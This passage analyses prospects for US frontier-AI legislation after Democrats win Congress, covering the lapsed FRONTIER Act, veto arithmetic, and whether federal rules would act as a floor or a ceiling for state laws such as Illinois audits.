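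Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects a push for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a Trump veto. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a bill and had not agreed whether it should override state law.

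How much of a company's framework remains enforceable would depend on whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws. Under a floor, Illinois could probably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, although someone would have to decide which law was more protective. If Congress blocked the state laws and imposed weaker federal duties, a company could again break parts of its framework without a statutory penalty, as long as it did not mislead its customers.
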